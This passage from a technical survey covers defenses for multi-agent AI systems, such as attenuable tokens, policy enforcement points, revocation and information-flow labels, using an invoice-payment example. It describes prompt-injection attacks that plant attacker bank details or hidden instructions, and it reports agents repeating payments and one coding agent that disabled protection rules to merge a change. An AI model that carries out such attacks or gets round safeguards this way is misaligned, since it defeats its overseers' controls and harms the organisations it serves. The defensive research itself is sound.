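Suppose an attacker hijacks the accounts agent. The agent can add a caveat that allows 50,000 euros, but every caveat must hold, so the limit stays at 4,200. It can't remove the expiry time, because the shortened macaroon would need s₄, and getting s₄ from s₅ would mean running HMAC backwards. It would need s₂ to change 4,200 to 4,900. The holder can narrow the token's authority but never widen it, a property called attenuation. The protection fails if the orchestrator leaves its own macaroon in a log or in shared memory, because the accounts agent could then use that one and avoid the three later caveats.

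The caveats also have to be the right ones. In attack (a), an orchestrator that copied the payee from the invoice would restrict the payment to the attacker's account, and the macaroon would still be valid. Taking the payee from the supplier ledger instead would block the attack. A hijacked orchestrator could leave out the payee caveat, so the company's firmest limits belong in the macaroon that the bank interface issues.

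A caveat can also require approval from a separate service, such as one where the finance lead signs off payments. The orchestrator creates a random key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat, one that the approval service can decrypt and one that the bank interface can decrypt. After the finance lead approves, the approval service uses the key to make a second macaroon, called a discharge, and the accounts agent sends both macaroons to the bank interface. The bank interface can check the discharge without contacting the approval service.

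All this takes little computing time. On the server Birgisson and colleagues used, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while a signature with RSA, a widely used public-key method, took 458 microseconds. Checking a whole macaroon in Python took about 96 microseconds.

### Biscuit, token exchange and the Agent Identity Protocol

A service needs the key K to check a macaroon, but anyone with K can also create one. That is acceptable when only the bank interface checks macaroons. If ten services shared K, each could forge macaroons that the other nine would accept.

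Biscuit avoids this by using public-key signatures. The issuer signs a first block that contains the permissions and a new public key, and gives the holder the matching private key. To narrow the token, the holder adds a block with further checks and another new public key, signs it with the current private key, and passes on the new private key. The holder should then destroy the old one. Removing or changing a block would require an earlier private key. According to its documentation, any application with the issuer's public key can verify a token. The checks use a version of Datalog, a logic language that can express rules such as "the tool must be on this list".

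*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones et al., 2020) uses a central server to narrow authority. The orchestrator sends its token to this authorisation server, which can issue a narrower one for the accounts agent. The server can apply company policy to every hand-over and log it, but no agent can delegate while the server is down. The standard permits delegation, in which the new token identifies both the agent and the person it acts for. It also permits impersonation, in which the agent appears to be that person, which would hide the agent from anyone who later investigated a payment.

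Long chains of agents are a weak point of token exchange. A token can list earlier agents in a field called "act", but the IETF draft *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026) notes that the standard has no agreed way to preserve and check this list over several exchanges. The agents don't sign their own steps either, so a careless server could combine a person's token from one task with an agent's token from another and sign a history that never happened. The draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to record the chain, some of which hide part of it for privacy. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), addresses a related problem, the lack of a consistent way in existing OAuth documents to describe an agent acting for someone.

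*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which adds named agents to Biscuit tokens and specifies how to send the tokens over MCP and A2A. The token's first block sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of hand-overs. Each agent that delegates adds a narrower block, signs it with its own key and must state a reason. The last agent can add a block that reports the result and the cost, though this is only its own claim. For a single hand-over, the protocol uses a simpler signed token.

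| | Who can narrow a token | Who can check it | What it records about earlier agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Any holder, offline | Services with the secret key | Their caveats, but not their names |
| Biscuit | Any holder, offline | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Their blocks, signed with throwaway keys |
| Token exchange | The authorisation server | Services that trust the server | An optional list that only the server signs |
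| Agent Identity Protocol (long chains) | Any holder, offline | Anyone who can find the issuer's public key | Their names, signatures and stated reasons |

Prakash tried six kinds of attack on the protocol, 100 times each, and it rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. The other two broke rules on the number of hand-overs and the stated reason. Ordinary tokens do not have these rules, so the comparison was bound to favour the new protocol. In ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash on a single computer, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.7 seconds.

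The budget in these tokens limits spending per token, but the protocol doesn't track the total. Subramanian and Sengupta describe a travel orchestrator with a budget of $5,000 that gives a flight agent $1,500. If the orchestrator gave $1,500 to each of four agents, every token would be narrower than the original, yet together they would allow $6,000. Some service therefore has to keep a running balance.

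### Binding a token to its holder

In their basic form, all of these are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. In attack (d), someone finds the accounts agent's token in a log and uses it from another machine. Narrow caveats would limit the thief to one invoice, but the bank interface would still accept the order. If the token were sender-constrained, the interface would reject the order because the thief lacks the agent's private key.

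One method builds on mutual TLS. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the accounts agent's certificate into the token, and the bank interface compares it with the certificate on the connection. The thief can copy the token and the certificate, but can't complete the connection without the private key. The method has the same problem with gateways as mutual TLS, and the agent needs a new token whenever SPIRE replaces its certificate.

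DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, puts the proof in the request itself:

1. The accounts agent creates a key pair, and the server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
2. For each request, the agent signs a small proof that contains the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
3. The bank interface checks the signature, confirms that the key matches the token and rejects proofs that are old, repeated or meant for another address.

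A thief who has only the token cannot make a new proof. Copying an old proof doesn't help either, provided the bank interface keeps a record of the numbers it has already received. The proof does not cover the body of the request, which would normally contain the amount and payee of a payment order. A compromised gateway could therefore change the account number and leave the proof valid, but the payee caveat in the macaroon would catch the change.

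Macaroons can be sender-constrained too. Madden (2024) lists standard OAuth fields that can serve as caveats, including the expiry time and the key the holder must prove it has. The orchestrator could add the accounts agent's key as a sixth caveat when it hands over the macaroon. Madden also cautions that macaroons have no formal standard.

None of these methods helps if the attacker can use the private key. An attacker's code on the accounts agent's machine might get the agent's own program to sign a request without copying the key. Like AIMS, Subramanian and Sengupta keep keys away from the model, in a separate program called a wallet. They recommend that the wallet give the same error message for every refusal, so that a hijacked model can't work out the wallet's rules by trial and error.

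### What common frameworks provide

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined whether popular tools for building agents include any of these protections. They assumed that any agent may be fully hijacked, and also required that a stolen credential not work elsewhere and that the log show who delegated what. They considered four threats:

- an attacker uses an agent as a confused deputy
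- a thief replays a stolen token
- injected text gets an agent permissions that its task does not require
- an attacker takes over a sub-agent that has too much authority

From these they derived eight requirements, including narrowing authority at every hand-over, binding tokens to their holders, keeping lifetimes short, supporting revocation and making decisions outside the model.

They applied this standard to three open-source frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and to MCP's July 2026 authorisation rules. They tested LangGraph with a script in place of the model, and it carried out tool calls that the agent's task did not allow. For CrewAI and AutoGen they read the code that runs tools, and for MCP the specification. By default, the three frameworks met none of the eight requirements and prevented none of the four attacks. None of them is presented as an authorisation system, and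 developers can add one.

MCP did somewhat better. It restricts each token to one server, so a token stolen from one server won't work on another, and its tokens can be short-lived. But it has no rule for narrowing authority from one agent to the next, and no record of delegation between agents. Many operators don't use the protections that MCP offers. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools with no authentication. In the same survey, all 119 of the OAuth servers tested had at least one flaw.

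Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that every tool call must pass through. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived token bound to the second agent's workload identity. For each call, it checks the token's signature, whether anyone has revoked the token, who is presenting it and whether the call satisfies its caveats, all without using a language model.

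The broker blocked all four threats in the researchers' scenarios. It also withstood 11 direct attacks on its design, including forging a token, removing or loosening a caveat, using an expired token, delegating a token that belonged to another agent and using a token whose parent had been revoked. It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens, but guessing a valid HMAC code is practically impossible, so this test was mainly a check for bugs in the code that reads tokens. As the researchers expected, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity along with the stolen token did get through, so the binding depends on attestation.

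The researchers also measured how much an attacker could do by taking over a sub-agent. They ran 2,000 random scenarios in an environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. With a shared bearer token, the sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions. With the broker, it could perform only the actions it had been granted for its task, 1.5 on average. Both numbers depend on the test setup, and a real accounts agent might need hundreds of actions. The more general result is that, with the broker, the sub-agent's reach depended on the size of its task and not on the size of the system.

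Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a new token took 5.4. Both are negligible compared with a model's response time, but a broker on a separate machine would add a network round trip to every call.

The evidence is limited because the tests used a synthetic environment and no live model. The researchers have not released the broker's code, so nobody else can repeat the tests. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The result for the first threat also needs careful interpretation, because a broker can stop an agent from misusing its authority only when the agent's token does not permit the harmful action.

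### What expiry buys

If a thief steals a five-minute token at a random moment, it has 2.5 minutes left on average, which is enough for 150 calls at one call a second. A one-hour token would allow 1,800 calls on average, and a 30-day key about 1.3 million. If nothing else limited the thief, even the five-minute token would allow 150 payments of 4,200 euros, or 630,000 euros in total.

Short lifetimes do much less to prevent a thief's first call. If the thief needs d seconds to start using a token that lasts T seconds, the chance that it still works is 1 − d/T. For a ten-second delay and a five-minute token, the chance is about 97%. Tokens would have to expire after 20 seconds to reduce it to 50%. Expiry therefore cannot replace binding the token to its holder for payments, where a single call can cause the damage.

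The calculation also assumes the theft happens at a random moment. Tokens in yesterday's log have all expired, but an attacker still on the agent's machine always has the full five minutes to use one.

Shorter token lifetimes make agents rely more on the issuer. An agent that runs continuously needs 288 five-minute tokens a day, and if the issuer fails, every agent that depends on it stops within five minutes. Prakash recommends lifetimes under an hour instead of a revocation system, and accepts that a thief can replay a token until it expires.

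### Revoking authority down a chain

Sometimes waiting for expiry is too slow. If the finance lead discovers at 10:01 that an invoice is fraudulent, the company needs to cancel the orchestrator's authority to pay it, along with any authority the orchestrator has already passed on.

Miller and colleagues describe a simple way to make delegated access revocable, which dates from 1974. Instead of giving Bob direct access to a resource, Alice gives him a forwarder, a small program that relays his requests to it. If Bob passes his access on to Ted, Ted's requests go through the same forwarder. When Alice switches it off, both lose access, even if she doesn't know about Ted.

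Macaroons allow something similar. If the bank interface keeps its secret keys in a database, deleting the key for one macaroon also disables every macaroon derived from it. But if the orchestrator uses one macaroon to pay twenty suppliers, deleting its key stops all twenty payments. A separate macaroon for each invoice would let the company cancel one payment without stopping the others.

Tokens that services check offline are harder to revoke, because the service has no way to learn that anything has changed. The Biscuit documentation says plainly that revocation needs information kept outside the token. Subramanian and Sengupta compare three ways to provide it:

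- Agents can use five-minute tokens and ask for new ones, which the issuer refuses after a revocation. A token already in use keeps working until it expires.
- Each token can refer to its parent, and the service can check every parent up to the original. This can cut off any branch of the chain, but takes longer as the chain grows.
- The issuer can publish a cryptographic accumulator, a compact value that lets a service check whether a token is still valid. This is the most complicated option to run.

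Birgisson and colleagues suggest another compromise, a caveat that requires a recent discharge from a revocation service. The agent has to fetch the discharge, but the bank interface can check it without contacting anyone. If discharges last 30 seconds, a revoked token stops working within 30 seconds.

### Replay with a fresh token

A service can prevent simple replay by accepting each token only once. But agents often repeat an action by accident, and they may request a new token when they do. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind AgentDID) calls this semantic replay. In its example, a user confirms one transfer of $500. The agent gets a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement never arrives. The agent then tries again with a second token, and another $500 leaves the account even though each token was used only once.

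Xu and colleagues tested how often agents do this by giving three families of models 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes. The agent proposed the same action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a delegation or restart. None of these repeats required an attacker, although someone who could delay or block replies might deliberately cause them. Three published tools that check whether an action is permitted stopped most unauthorised first actions but none of the repeats.

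The researchers' remedy, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of each approval, separate from any token:

1. When the user confirms an action, a ledger creates a record for that action and that confirmation. A second request for the same approval returns the existing record.
2. Before the payment, the program marks the record as "prepared". The database allows this only once, even if two agents try at the same moment.
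3. The program sends the payment with a fixed reference number, which the bank uses to recognise repeats.
4. When the bank confirms the payment, the program marks the record as "committed". If the program crashes before that, it retries with the same number and the bank returns the earlier result.

CapLease prevented every duplicate in the tests, including 12,000 tests in which the researchers killed and restarted the program at various points. It took 0.92 milliseconds on average. A second version, which kept all the details on a server and gave the agent only a reference to them, worked equally well, so the protection comes from the permanent record rather than the kind of token. However, if the bank ignores the reference number, a crash at the wrong moment can still cause a second payment.

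The ledger must also detect when two differently written requests mean the same thing. Rules written for each tool cut the share of matching requests it missed from 13.9% to 0.9%, and the system never treated two different actions as the same. The system still depends on correct descriptions of the tools. When the researchers labelled tools that change data as read-only, 97% of their 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action.

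The same ledger settles the order when a revocation and a payment arrive together. If the ledger records the revocation first, the payment cannot start, but a payment that is already "prepared" goes ahead. The ledger can also solve the travel-budget problem, because an agent that delegates part of its budget must first reserve that part in the ledger. After three agents had received $1,500 each, only $500 would remain for the fourth. However, the orchestrator loses the main convenience of a macaroon, because it must now contact a central service to delegate spending.

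## Checking each tool call outside the model

A narrow token protects the company only if a program checks every payment order against it. Security engineers call this principle complete mediation, and Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described it in 1975. It requires a check on every use of authority, even if a similar request was allowed a minute ago. In a network of agents, an enforcement point makes this check. It is a component outside the model that every request must go through, and it allows or refuses each one.

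### One payment call, step by step

Suppose an approved invoice arrives and the accounts agent's model proposes a transfer of 4,200 euros. The program around the model turns this output into a structured call, with a tool name and two arguments, the payee's account and the amount. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, presents an enforcement point called ScopeGate that would handle the call like this:

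1. It looks up the tool in the company's policy and refuses any tool that has no entry.
2. It compares the arguments with lists of permitted values. Here, the payee must be one of the supplier accounts that the company has verified.
3. It checks that the amount is a real number between zero and 5,000 euros.
4. It checks that the surrounding program has supplied a reference number, so that a repeated order does not become a second payment.
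5. It allows the call only if every check passes. Any error counts as a refusal.

No language model takes part in the decision, but small mistakes in the code can still let a bad call through. An early version of ScopeGate accepted the amount NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for an undefined result. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a check that only rejects amounts above the limit accepts it.

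ScopeGate either allows or refuses each tool call. A company could add a third outcome, in which a payment to an unfamiliar account waits until the finance lead approves or rejects it.

The enforcement point can run inside the agent's program, beside it or in a central gateway, as long as every call with real effects passes through it. The code in attack (c) avoids the check by opening its own network connection.

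### Permission to pay a particular account

In attack (a), the invoice carries false bank details. The accounts agent is allowed to use the transfer tool, the account number has the right format, and the amount is under the limit. If the policy only lists the tools each agent may use, the payment goes through. ScopeGate would refuse it at step 2 because the attacker's account is not on the verified list.

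Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. All of them let developers choose an agent's tools, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. Dantuluri and Sundi's audit found the same gap. A company can restrict the access key it gives Stripe's toolkit, but within those restrictions the toolkit forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. In a demonstration with a simulated payment service, LangChain carried out a call that replaced a merchant's payout account with an attacker's, while ScopeGate refused the same call.

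Some models propose an unauthorised call much more often than others. In a test of 27 models given planted instructions that looked like part of the task, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. Mellafe Zuvic considers the cheaper models suitable for high-volume work, which would include paying small invoices.

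ScopeGate refused all 48 malformed or disguised calls in one test. In another, it refused all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls, but that is a small sample. If ScopeGate wrongly refused one in four legitimate calls, it would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict list of payees on 20 pairings of a banking task with an attack. The list cut the share of tasks completed in normal use from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Both models resisted the attack without any help, so the list prevented no successful attack.

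The invoice company would face the same problem whenever it adds a supplier or an existing supplier changes banks, because somebody has to update the list. If an agent updates it from incoming mail, an attacker can send new bank details first and the invoice later. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output at any stage. A person could confirm a new account by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

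### Rules that people write

Hand-written rules work best when they list allowed actions rather than forbidden ones. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass. Rashidi also points out that every enforcement mechanism in the survey relies on a trusted policy author, so none deals with mistakes in the policy itself.

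*NOMOS* (2026) translates a written policy into checks on tool calls, and its tests show how a mistake in that translation can let an attack through. The tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that combines everyday tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work with planted instructions. On the banking and Slack tasks, no malicious call ran in any of the attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful, though its score does not cover every diverted payment. On the travel tasks, the checks let through an attacker's calendar event because one translated rule was weaker than the policy clause it came from.

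### Rules that a model writes for each task

People can't write a separate policy for every request an assistant might receive. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the rules instead. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

1. The policy model reads the user's request and the available tools. Its first policy allows only a search for Alice's email.
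2. An ordinary program checks each tool call, applying rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them. It blocks any call that matches no rule.
3. After each call, the policy model decides whether the policy might need an update. It does not see the result of the call yet, so planted text in the result cannot influence this decision.
4. If an update seems necessary, the policy model reads the result and proposes one. Alice wants a summary of recent emails posted on Slack, so the new policy adds tools for reading mail and posting to Slack.
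5. A solver, which is a program for proving logical statements, compares the new policy with the old one.

The solver checks whether the new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed. If so, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval, as 6% of updates on AgentDojo did. If a planted email causes the policy model to propose allowing the inbox to be forwarded to a stranger, the solver detects the wider permission and the approver can refuse it.

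*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses a simpler method. A classifier reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. The agent's role limits which permissions it can receive, and the agent cannot communicate with the classifier to request more.

### Mandatory access control

Mandatory access control applies a central policy to all agents, whatever the task, and the agents cannot change it. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a system, SEAgent, in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is trustworthy or private. While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of their messages and tool calls. Before each call, it searches the graph for a path that matches a rule, trying the most specific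 rules first. The matching rule determines whether SEAgent blocks the call, allows it or asks the user. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call, whereas ScopeGate and Progent would refuse it.

One of SEAgent's rules blocks a sensitive action if the path to it began with an untrusted outside source, however many agents lie between. This would stop attack (a), but also every legitimate payment, because each one starts with an email from outside. The company could have SEAgent ask the finance lead each time, but that would defeat much of the system's purpose. Labelling incoming mail as trusted instead would remove the protection.

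### A separate source for each part of a permission

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system that divides a permission into fields and lets only one source fill each field. The user's request provides the goal, destinations and approvals. Workflow instructions provide the procedure, and the tool's description provides the interface. Files and tool results provide only data.

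In one example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report an issue in a named software repository. Hidden text in one PDF names the attacker's repository instead. A model drafts a "lease", a short-lived permission for one action, and an ordinary program checks whether the repository's name appears in the user's request. The attacker's repository doesn't appear there, so the program refuses.

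With this rule, an invoice could supply a reference number but never the payee's account. The company's standing instruction doesn't list any accounts either, so someone would have to authorise the supplier ledger as the source for that field. IntentCap so far relies on knowing where a value came from, which the data-flow layer covers.

### Limits on which agent acts next

A company can also restrict the order of calls. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts control-flow integrity, a property from software security, to networks of agents. A network has this property if its tool calls can only follow a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. The contents of an invoice can determine which branch of the plan the agents take, but cannot add a branch in which they mail out the ledger.

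*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) limits authority along a chain of calls. If agents 0 to k call one another in turn, and Tᵢ is the set of tools that agent i may use, the chain has only the tools they all share:

T = T₀ ∩ T₁ ∩ … ∩ Tₖ

The rule also sets a maximum length for the chain, and an action needs approval if any agent on the chain requires approval. A mail-reading agent that called the accounts agent directly could not trigger a transfer, because it has no transfer permission. But the attack by Triedman and colleagues could still work. The file-reading agent returns the planted text to the orchestrator as its result, and the orchestrator makes the next call itself, so the file-reading agent isn't on that call's chain.

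*Agentproof* (2026) examines the planned routes before the system starts and can find one that bypasses a human approval step. It does not address prompt injection.

An agent can make the right calls in the right order but with the wrong values, as in attack (a). Ji and colleagues showed this with CaMeL, a single-agent system that fixes its plan before it reads outside text. The user asked it to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL read the message and granted access, as planned, but to an ID that the attacker had planted.

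### Attack success and lost work

| Method | Test | Successful attacks | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for each task, tested by Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo with GPT-4o | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | Little change |
| The same system, tested by *SecureClaw* (2026) | AgentDojo, 629 attacks and 97 harmless tasks | 3.8% | 60.8% of harmless tasks completed |
| A model picks the tools but sets no limits on arguments | 76 AgentDojo tasks | 6.5% | 69.7%, against 67.1% undefended |
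| Mandatory access control | AgentDojo | 0%, down from 39.1% | In a separate test, false alarms on 0% to 5.1% of tasks |
| A source for each field | 3,746 replayed security events | None accepted | 2,554 of 2,556 checks passed |
| A plan fixed in advance (CaMeL) | Same tasks as *SecureClaw*'s test of Progent | 0% | 29.9% of harmless tasks completed |

The teams used different models and setups, so small differences between rows mean little. *SecureClaw* provides the fairest comparison because it ran Progent and CaMeL on the same tasks. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only half as many harmless tasks as Progent.

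The figures for simply choosing which tools an agent can call come from *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), which found that also limiting arguments and call order stopped only a few more percentage points of attacks. Shi and colleagues found that agents completed less work with a similar filter than with Progent, and that the filter stopped fewer attacks, because it either removes a tool or leaves it unrestricted. The benchmark average is misleading for the invoice system because the accounts agent needs the transfer tool, so choosing tools does nothing to stop attack (a).

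Most of Progent's benefit comes from the first policy, which alone cut successful attacks to 2.5%. The 1.0% in the table assumes a careless user who approves every wider permission, and careful human review brought it to zero. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also observed no successful attacks when it ran Progent with hand-written rules. On a second benchmark, Progent's generated rules cut the attack success rate from 70.3% without a defence to 3.9%. The remaining attacks succeeded mostly because the attackers' tools had names and descriptions close to those of legitimate ones.

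There is less evidence that these checks protect networks of agents. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on a coordinator with six specialist agents, where it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that otherwise worked. Ji and colleagues demonstrated SEAgent's protection between agents in a single scenario, in which a malicious search agent asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door. Their larger multi-agent tests measured speed and task completion with policy enforcement switched off.

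Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded events through IntentCap and have not yet measured attacks on a running agent. They showed that separating the four sources matters. When they merged all four into one trusted source, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have refused.

### Harmful actions that the rules allow

Even a perfect policy permits some harm. If a real supplier inflates an invoice from 4,200 to 4,900 euros, the payment passes the check because the payee is on the list and the amount is under the limit. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the task's own permissions. In tests of *NOMOS*, injected payments still went to known payees, and one agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the written policy did not forbid.

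Agents also overstep when no attacker is involved. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than asked while staying within their permissions. Rashidi cites a measured rate of up to 17.1% for harmless but unrequested actions.

*Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) reports figures that the security vendor Pluto Security collected from workplace AI conversations in September and October 2026. Of 74,037 findings of at least medium risk, 55% involved agents misusing tools they had legitimately received, and under 1% involved hijacking by prompt injection. In one case, a project's protection rules blocked a coding agent from merging a change, so the agent turned the rules off, merged the change and turned them back on. In 94% of the organisations that used agents heavily, at least one session ran with permission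 prompts turned off. These figures show that agents often have enough access to cause trouble, but they don't measure how much of that access the agents need.

### Rules from a misled model

Mellafe Zuvic would reject generated policies, because the text that corrupts a tool call could also corrupt the policy meant to block that call. Shi and colleagues reply that the initial policy depends only on the user's request and that widening permissions requires approval. When they planted instructions to loosen the policy and approved every change, attacks succeeded only slightly more often.

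This works for a specific request such as "email Alice an update", but the invoice system has only a general instruction to pay approved invoices, so the first policy might allow transfers of up to 5,000 euros to any account. After reading the fraudulent invoice, the policy model might restrict transfers to the account printed on it. The solver would classify this as a narrower permission and Progent would apply it automatically, leaving the attacker's account as the only one the agent could pay. Progent guarantees that permissions don't grow without approval, but not that the remaining ones are correct. It also supports fixed rules that generated ones cannot override, so a hand-written rule forbidding payments to unverified accounts would block the transfer.

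The classifier in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* has a related weakness. An attacker who can influence the task description can raise the agent's permissions to the limit for its role. In a network of agents, this may be easy, because an orchestrator often writes task descriptions for other agents after reading outside text.

### Changes between the check and the payment

A correct decision can become wrong before anyone acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes this problem for agents, which read something in one step and rely on it in a later one. If an attacker changes it in between, the agent acts on outdated information. For example, the finance lead might approve an invoice at 10:00, and the attacker replace the attachment before the accounts agent opens it at 10:05.

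Rashidi describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user answered the prompt asking whether to trust it. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

The usual fix is to make the check and the action inseparable. IntentCap checks every field and uses up the permission in one operation just before the action. For the invoice, the approval should cover an exact amount and account, and the enforcement point should send those same values to the bank, without letting the agent read them again.

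### Approval by habit

Human approval is the fallback in most of these designs. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well it works, using 113 participants from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model handled some actions and referred the rest to the user. The last group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

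People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Model review with referrals blocked 53.9%, and rules set in advance blocked 39.6%, though the gap between the last two may be due to chance. The rules performed poorly because people deferred most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that came up. Participants in all three groups still reported a strong sense of control. The assistant was not under attack and no real money was at stake, so the study doesn't show how often people would approve a fraudulent payment.

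Experts also grow careless with approval prompts. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may therefore have replaced prompts with closer supervision.

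*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user approval contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompts gave users too little information. For instance, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

In attack (a), a prompt to approve 4,200 euros for a familiar supplier would look just as routine. The finance lead could catch the fraud if the prompt appeared only for unfamiliar accounts and showed the new account number next to the one the company had paid before.

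## Tracking untrusted and confidential data through agents

An enforcement point can check an account number against a list, but it often can't determine whether the number came from the supplier ledger or from a stranger's email. By the time a payment order arrives, several agents have read, shortened and rewritten the invoice it is based on. Information-flow control keeps that history attached to the data through taint labels, which record how far the company trusts a source or who may read the data. Whenever an agent derives something new from labelled data, the system copies the labels to the result.

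### Denning's lattice and the rule for a model call

In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed giving every piece of data a label and ranking the labels by how restrictive they are. Data may flow only to an equally or more restrictive label, so facts can move from a public web page into a secret report but not the other way. The labels form a lattice, in which any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that respects the limits of both.

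In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) put two labels on everything an agent handles: an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the data. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result counts as trusted only if both pieces were, and only people on both lists may read it. For example, if Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both.

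In ordinary software, the code shows which inputs go into which output. A language model offers no such code, so the cautious rule assumes that everything in its context influenced its answer. If the context holds n messages, the answer gets these labels:

integrity = trusted only if messages 1 to n are all trusted

readers = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Here Rᵢ is the list of people who may read message i, and ∩ keeps only the names that appear on every list.

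Costa and colleagues' system checks the labels before each tool call. A call with serious consequences, such as a transfer, may go ahead only if its label is trusted. A call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. An ordinary program makes both checks, so the wording of an attack doesn't affect the result.

### Labelling one invoice

Suppose the finance staff and the bank may read the company's payment records, and each supplier may also read its own invoices. The labels for one payment would then be:

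| Step | Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's standing instruction | Trusted | Finance staff, bank |
| 2 | Emailed invoice | Untrusted | Finance staff, bank, supplier |
| 3 | Mail reader's notes on the invoice | Untrusted | Finance staff, bank |
| 4 | Orchestrator's request to the accounts agent | Untrusted | Finance staff, bank |
| 5 | Ledger entry that the accounts agent looks up | Untrusted | Finance staff, bank |
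| 6 | Transfer order | Untrusted | Finance staff, bank |

The notes in step 3 combine the labels of the instruction and the invoice, because the mail reader's model had both in its context. The result in step 5 is labelled untrusted, even though the company trusts its own ledger, because an untrusted request determined which entry the tool fetched. Under the rule of Costa and colleagues, a tool's result takes on the labels of both the request and the stored data.

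In attack (a), the order to pay the attacker's account reaches step 6 with an untrusted label, and the first check blocks it. In attack (b), the report agent tries to mail the ledger to an outside address, and the second check blocks the message because that address isn't on the ledger's list of readers. Paraphrasing the ledger wouldn't help the attacker, because the paraphrase would have the same list of readers.

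Used alone, the second check still restricts where an agent can send confidential data after planted text has influenced the agent, but it doesn't prevent that influence.

### When the labels block ordinary work

A genuine invoice produces the same table, so the first check would refuse every payment the company wants to make. This problem is called over-tainting or label creep.

Labels restrict an agent more the longer it runs. Microsoft includes Costa and colleagues' system as an experimental feature in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. In the documentation, Microsoft warns that once an untrusted item enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the item. An orchestrator that read an untrusted email at nine o'clock therefore could not make a payment that the finance lead requested at eleven. Confidentiality labels have a similar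 effect. An agent that has seen the confidential ledger can't send a supplier the company's opening hours.

Costa and colleagues measured how much label checks reduced task completion on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Averaged over the benchmark's four kinds of task, a simple agent completed 84% of tasks without the checks and 42% with them. On the Slack tasks, the rate fell from 93% to 20%.

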